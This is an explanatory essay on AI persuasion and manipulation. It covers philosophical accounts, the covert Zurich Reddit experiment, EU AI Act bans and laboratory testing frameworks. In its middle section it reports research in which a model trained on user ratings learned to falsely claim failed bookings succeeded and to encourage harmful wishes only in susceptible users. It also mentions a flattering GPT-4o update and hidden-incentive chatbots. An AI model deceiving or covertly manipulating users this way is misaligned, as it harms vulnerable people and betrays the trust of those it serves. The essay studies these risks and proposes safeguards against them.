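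On Noggle's account, omission is manipulative when the speaker intends to hide something relevant, like a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation pays its managers. A speaker who leaves out a premise because the listener already knows it is only being brief. Both kinds of omission can produce the same text, so a transcript alone may not show whether the speaker was being manipulative. An auditor would also need the system's estimates of what the listener knew and would have doubted, which is a practical reason to prefer an explicit user model.

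A designer doesn't have to decide which of these theories is right. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. In the student's case, the designer might ask whether the system should be allowed to record distress at all.

### The defence of tailoring, and the replies

Doctors and teachers routinely tailor what they say to their listeners, and would do their jobs badly if they didn't. Ana needs to hear that yoga eases stress, but Ben doesn't. An argument that isn't tailored to its audience can leave some of them no better informed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. A definition of manipulation that covered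 all intentional influence would therefore include teaching.

There may also be no neutral way to present a choice. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first. The encyclopedia offers the analogy of a passenger on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, a persuasion system has to open with some argument, but its designers are still responsible for how it chooses that argument.

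The comparison with doctors is weaker when a system can hold a different conversation with each of a million listeners, because nobody will read most of those conversations. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that companies may be unable to monitor or reconstruct all the versions of a message they generate. The usual legal standard of how a reasonable person would understand a message is also poorly suited to one aimed at a single individual at a particular moment.

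Secrecy matters too. Patients know that their doctor wants them to stop smoking, and can guess why the doctor asks about their family. Someone talking to a shop's chatbot may not know that it is meant to persuade them or that it has a profile of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Listeners can inspect the arguments they are shown, but not those the system withheld because of their profile.

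Unequal knowledge isn't unique to machines, since doctors also know more than their patients, but the gap is harder to manage in a fast conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces AI's lead mainly to how quickly it supplies information. Listeners have no time to check it. In the same series of experiments, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, and the same skill could also help a fraudster.

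Listeners also can't rely on their own sense of whom to trust. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could move belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it. Later corrections reversed the damage.

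The remaining reply is that a doctor has a duty to the patient, whereas the owner of a persuasion system chooses its goal and may profit from it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. On that definition, even the true argument about the healthy eating course could be manipulative if the system's real aim was to sell places. Together with secrecy, this is the strongest reply, because good doctors and teachers don't steer people towards hidden goals. It also allows tailoring that the listener has asked for. A student who signs up for help with quitting has agreed to the goal, unlike one who came to ask about exam dates.

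### What people say they would accept

In the mid-2010s, for the paper *Is It Morally Acceptable for a System to Lie to Persuade Me?*, Marco Guerini, Fabio Pianesi and Oliviero Stock asked people to judge persuaders in moral dilemmas. The persuader was a person or a machine, and used plain argument, an appeal to positive or negative emotions, or a lie. People found persuasion mildly acceptable overall. Their judgements depended on whether the argument was valid, but not on whether the persuader was a machine. In a follow-up study by the same researchers, many people began with a low opinion of persuasion by machines in general, but this did not predict how they judged particular cases.

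These judgements concerned dilemmas in which persuasion could serve a good end, and people may be less tolerant of it in politics. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports penalties in the United States and the United Kingdom both for trying to persuade and for using AI. It also points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change among people who have to take part in the conversation, not whether they consider it legitimate. Acceptance would not settle the moral question, since people can only approve of the tactics they know about.

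### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView without telling its members or moderators. The comments, 1,783 of them according to The Decoder, came from dozens of accounts. According to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025), the researchers reviewed them before posting.

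The university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* recounts that the researchers then began to personalise replies using guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location, without seeking approval for the change. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts also posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

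The personalised replies had the highest success rate, at 18%, and users did not notice that they came from a machine. That success rate is poor evidence that tailoring works. Pursuit criticises the study for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the forum rewards replies.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation". The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit then made formal legal demands. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval, that they were studying a real danger, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*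 (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but formally warned the lead researcher. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university also promised to review how it assesses such studies, and that the researchers decided not to publish.

All three accounts support the moderators' charge, at least for the invented identities. Members of this forum had asked for arguments against their views, so they had agreed to persuasion, but not by a machine posing as a trauma survivor. The false identities would have been deceptive even without personalisation. The profiling also used personal traits that people had not offered for that purpose.

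### Training that singles out susceptible users

The Zurich researchers chose to deceive people, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows how targeted manipulation can arise when nobody asks for it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model rated its replies as a user might, and training made the well-rated replies more likely.

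The original model had behaved well in nearly all the tests, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users gave low ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would have a good experience and then rate the model highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

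In those settings, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of simulated users in therapy-like conversations. Most now preferred sound advice, and as few as 2% gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. The model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of that minority while advising everyone else properly. It identified the minority from background text that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

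A random sample of these conversations would contain mostly good advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the trained models no worse than before. Adding safety examples to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using language models to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

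Noggle's 1996 account makes it hard to say who manipulated these users, because no person was trying to lead them astray. The four questions from Carroll and colleagues fit this case better. The reward gave the model an incentive, and the model's behaviour was systematic, since it depended on who the user was. Klenk's account also applies, because the training did not reward the model for giving users good reasons.

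Targeting was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the background text made it nearly explicit which users were susceptible, and real users give less obvious clues. The users were also simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the setting about harmful actions unrealistic. They argue only that some minority of real users probably gives this kind of feedback.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It later said that the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because the model flattered users in general, the episode supports the worry about training on user feedback more than the worry about targeting. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in human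 users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could quietly change the views of people who use its chatbot. The study recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot built for the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

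| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift towards the chatbot's side on a $1,500 monthly payment** | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| **95% confidence interval** | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| **Average shift on a 0 to 100 attitude scale** | About 1 | About 12 |
| **Typical length of the argument** | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

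The first row counts neutral answers as votes against the payment, as if it were a ballot proposal. The covert effect could be zero on this measure, but a more sensitive three-question index showed a small shift.

The result was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it do so, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. But rarity explains only part of the gap, because a passing remark in an answer about something else is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The estimated effect on people who did receive the covert arguments was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

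Participants who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but this would increase the risk of detection.

This is reassuring about one kind of hidden influence, but it complicates the idea that secrecy is the main danger. People recognised that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them far more than the hidden treatment did, so telling people about an attempt to persuade them may do little to protect them. The hidden-influence account still classes the weaker treatment as the manipulative one, because it judges an influence by how it works, not by how strong it is.

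Velez and colleagues studied one issue on which few people have firm views, and expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. But they deliberately gave the models restrained instructions and did not train them to be more persuasive. The covert chatbot tailored which side it took but did not look for susceptible users, so the experiment doesn't test the behaviour Williams and colleagues found. An average could also hide that behaviour. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be 1 point.

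## Rules, tests and design choices that limit manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence by AI systems, and both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
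3. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The vulnerability ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. A regulator must also show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

The fine for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

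In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret the bans. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as non-binding in *Prohibited practices*. The Commission interprets the ban on manipulation as applying even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system can learn to manipulate from feedback, as the chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings did. The ban can also apply to influence that people notice but cannot resist. Persuasion, including appeals to emotion, remains lawful if the system is open about its objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it for themselves.

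A regulation published on 24 July 2026 added two bans to the list, effective 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The bans cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion.

### A chatbot that infers distress

The Commission counts techniques as manipulative if they exploit "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. Holding back the warning about lung cancer until the student is distressed therefore probably counts as manipulative if the system infers the distress from the student's messages.

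It is harder to show that the timing distorts the student's behaviour, but a regulator needs to show only that this is likely. The usual benchmark is an average member of the group the system targets. When manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission also lets regulators consider the effect on a specific individual.

The case would probably fail on the requirement of significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. It considers significant harm unlikely because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The table shows the same reasoning for other uses of distress.

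| What the chatbot does when it infers distress | Is significant harm likely? | Does the manipulation ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Warns the student about lung cancer** | No | Probably not |
| **Sells the student an expensive, useless remedy** | Yes, if the loss is large for them | Probably, if distress changes the decision |
| **Urges the student to exercise without rest or water** | Yes | Probably, if the student is likely to follow the advice |
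| **Argues for abolishing tuition fees** | Hard to show | Probably not |

The exercise case comes from the Commission's example of a well-being chatbot whose advice could cause a heart attack. The Commission thinks such a system would be illegal if the provider had not taken suitable precautions, even if it never intended the chatbot to give that advice.

The AI Act therefore permits some influence that philosophers would call manipulation. This is deliberate, because the Commission wants regulators to give a narrow interpretation to bans that carry such high fines. Consumer law prohibits some of this influence, since its ban on misleading and aggressive commercial practices does not require significant harm. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. A shop's chatbot could therefore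 break consumer law without breaking the AI Act, but a health charity's chatbot that sells nothing might not break either law.

The vulnerability ban does not protect a student merely for being distressed. The Commission excludes states that anyone might experience, such as loneliness, although exploiting them can still fall under the manipulation ban. A long-term mental impairment counts as a disability, and severe debt can count as an economic situation, so two students who receive the same message could have different legal protection.

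The Act's rules on emotion recognition also depend on the data a system uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes heart rate, facial expressions and typing rhythm but not the meaning of written text. A university that required students to use a chatbot that inferred distress from their heart rate would break a separate ban on emotion recognition in education, unless a narrow medical or safety exception applied. Outside schools and workplaces, such a system is high-risk but legal. A chatbot that infers the same distress from the message "I failed my exam and I can't stop crying" is not subject to the emotion-recognition rules.

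This distinction makes little sense for persuasion. Nobody showed that the signals in the headset experiment identified emotions correctly, whereas the student's sentence leaves little doubt about what the student felt.

### What people must be told, and what data a system may use

Since August 2026, providers of chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission considers repeated reminders likely to be necessary when people seek health advice or may be in distress. Users of the stop-smoking chatbot would fit both descriptions.

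The notice does not have to mention that the chatbot is trying to persuade the user or has a profile of them. AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for. Under the AI Act, people must be told when emotion recognition is used on them, but not what it is used for.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to explain why it is using the data. The company should collect no more than it needs. Health data and political opinions have extra protection. People can also ask to see their data and have errors corrected.

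These rules probably cover a user model's guesses as well as its facts. The Court of Justice has ruled that a German credit score, which estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, is profiling. By the same reasoning, estimating a 0.7 probability that a named student worries about their weight would be profiling. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

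The rules are strictest for online political advertising. An advertiser may target people only with their explicit consent and with data collected from them, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. Such profiles added little in the British trials, so campaigners may not lose much. The regulation concerns advertising, so it is less clear when it would apply to a general-purpose chatbot that brings up politics in ordinary conversation.

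In the United States, the main general protection is the federal ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A narrower California law, passed in 2018, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Someone who discloses that the bot is artificial does not break that law, however the bot's arguments are selected.

### How laboratories test for manipulation

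Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The current *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists manipulation under misuse, a category that fits a fraudster using a model against other people better than it fits a chatbot that learns to exploit its own users.

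OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability. It no longer tracks persuasion, as the earlier version did, because OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that the removal seemed reasonable, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and OpenAI could address misuse through its terms of service. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing and pointed to the old "Critical" threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief.

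A model that met the threshold would clearly be dangerous, but a test for that threshold would miss a chatbot that manipulates only a few susceptible people. Terms of service also do nothing about manipulation that a model learns in training.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The same four risks appear in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion.

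Many persuasion tests have measured only how persuasive a model is. In 2024, OpenAI compared its o1 model's replies to ChangeMyView posts with people's replies, and placed the model between the 80th and 90th percentile for persuasiveness. Such a score does not measure whether a model persuaded people with a better argument or an invented source.

Google DeepMind (2026) measures a model's efficacy, or how well it changes minds, and its propensity, or how readily it uses manipulative tactics. Its researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign each person to material without AI or to a model with either explicit or non-explicit steering. They then measure attitudes again, observe what participants do and debrief them. Comparing the two kinds of steering can show whether a model manipulates people only when told to.

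The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, the open conversation influenced people far more than the covert arguments did, so a test of success would flag the open conversation, while a test of means would flag the covert arguments. A laboratory needs both tests because a manipulative tactic that fails today may work once the model improves.

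Testing for targeted manipulation also requires many conversations. If only 2% of users are susceptible, as in one of the simulations with user feedback, an auditor has to sample about 150 users at random for a 95% chance of including one. A more efficient test would run the same conversation twice, changing only a sign of vulnerability, such as whether the student mentions the failed exam. If the chatbot is more insistent in one version, the auditor has direct evidence of what it is exploiting, but the auditor still has to guess which signs to try.

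Laboratories mostly run these tests on their own models. An analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Independent testing would require companies to spend money and give outsiders access to their models, but without it the public has to trust a company's account of its own product.

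### Disclosure changes opinions of the persuader more than opinions of the claim

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI wrote the message, others that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

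Telling people that they are being targeted does not reliably protect them either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella and colleagues, 2025) found that advertisements matched to people's personalities kept their persuasive advantage even when people were warned. In the headset experiment, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive when they knew about the sensing, but their opinions did not clearly shift less.

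People can distrust a persuader and still find its argument convincing. This does not always mean that a notice disclosing the persuader is a machine has failed, because the argument may be good, but people may be equally persuaded by a bad one.

Warnings that give people a reason and a chance to prepare counterarguments may work better than "You are talking to an AI". A 2003 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn found that people who knew a persuasive message was coming were generally more resistant to it. A chatbot's warning could say, "This chatbot will try to persuade you to join our programme and may mention your worries." Such a warning could also make a student dismiss good advice about smoking, so designers should measure whether it helps people reject bad arguments without also rejecting good ones.

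These experiments may underestimate how much disclosure protects people, because participants generally have to read the message or finish the conversation, whereas a real listener can close the window. A notice could protect people by prompting them to leave, even if it made those who stayed no harder to persuade. The company would lose part of its audience, which gives companies a reason to make their notices easy to overlook.

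### Letting the listener see and limit the user model

A system could show the student what it has recorded and let them correct it: "You want to quit. You are worried about gaining weight. You seem upset today." One study of a dashboard built from a language model's internal representation of its user reported that people appreciated seeing it and felt more in control. The study did not test whether the dashboard protected anyone from manipulation.

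The student might find the third line intrusive, and knowing that is useful. The system probably should not choose arguments based on an entry that its designer would be embarrassed to show the listener.

However, inspection requires a written record of distress, which is sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse. Checking the record also takes effort from a user who is already upset. Inspection covers only the explicit user model, so the designer also has to test the replies.

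A stronger measure is to limit which data may affect the choice of argument. For a persuasion system that must not exploit distress, the designer could require that

P(argument | permitted data, distress) = P(argument | permitted data, no distress)

The student's distress must not change how likely the student is to hear any given argument. The paired test described above can check this for a sample of conversations. The system would still be allowed to use what the student has said about weight, so it could answer that worry.

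The trials of tailoring suggest that a designer could base arguments on the listener's own words, without using age, politics or personality, and lose little persuasiveness.

However, applying the rule strictly would also prevent the system from being considerate. A student who has just failed an exam may need a gentler conversation, and one with an eating disorder should not hear arguments about weight. A better rule would let the system respond to signs of vulnerability by removing an argument, postponing it or bringing in a human adviser, but never by becoming more likely to use a persuasive argument. Withholding information can also mislead, so a person should decide in advance which arguments the system may remove and which facts it must always give.

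### Penalising false claims

Developers can also change what they reward. Instead of rewarding a model only for moving a listener's belief, they can subtract a penalty for each false claim:

Reward = change in belief − λ × number of false claims

Suppose one reply would move the student 6 points with three false claims, and another would move them 5 points with none. If the penalty λ is 0.5 per false claim, the rewards are 4.5 and 5, so training favours the honest reply. But if the fact-checker catches only 60% of false claims, the expected penalty falls to 0.9 and the dishonest reply scores higher, at 5.1. The developer would need a λ above about 0.56 for the honest reply to score higher again, and a high penalty might make the model avoid true claims that the checker often marks as false.

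The penalty should depend on both the number and the share of false claims. Otherwise a model that makes three false claims among 40 true ones could receive only a small penalty.

The strongest evidence for such constraints comes from the experiment in which language models argued for and against conspiracy theories. When the researchers instructed a model to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote the theories. This suggests that accuracy limits harmful persuasion more than useful persuasion, since a conspiracy theorist has far fewer true arguments to use than a stop-smoking service. The British trials also found no sign that false claims made the models more persuasive. But an instruction is easier to remove than training, and neither study tested the formula above.

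The formula would not penalise a system for misleading people with true facts, as in the plane-crash example. Checking for omissions is harder than checking accuracy because someone has to decide what the listener needed to know. For the stop-smoking programme, a health service could require every conversation to include the success rate and the main alternatives, whatever the user model predicts.

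The programme would probably lose some members because of that requirement. A student who learns that most people who join do not quit may stay at home, and could be worse off as a result. Health services can keep more freedom to tailor their arguments, because the AI Act does not prohibit even subliminal techniques in lawful psychological treatment when the patient has given explicit consent. But a student in distress may be the least able to read a consent form carefully, so the service should ask for consent when students enrol, before it has any reason to use what it infers about their mood.
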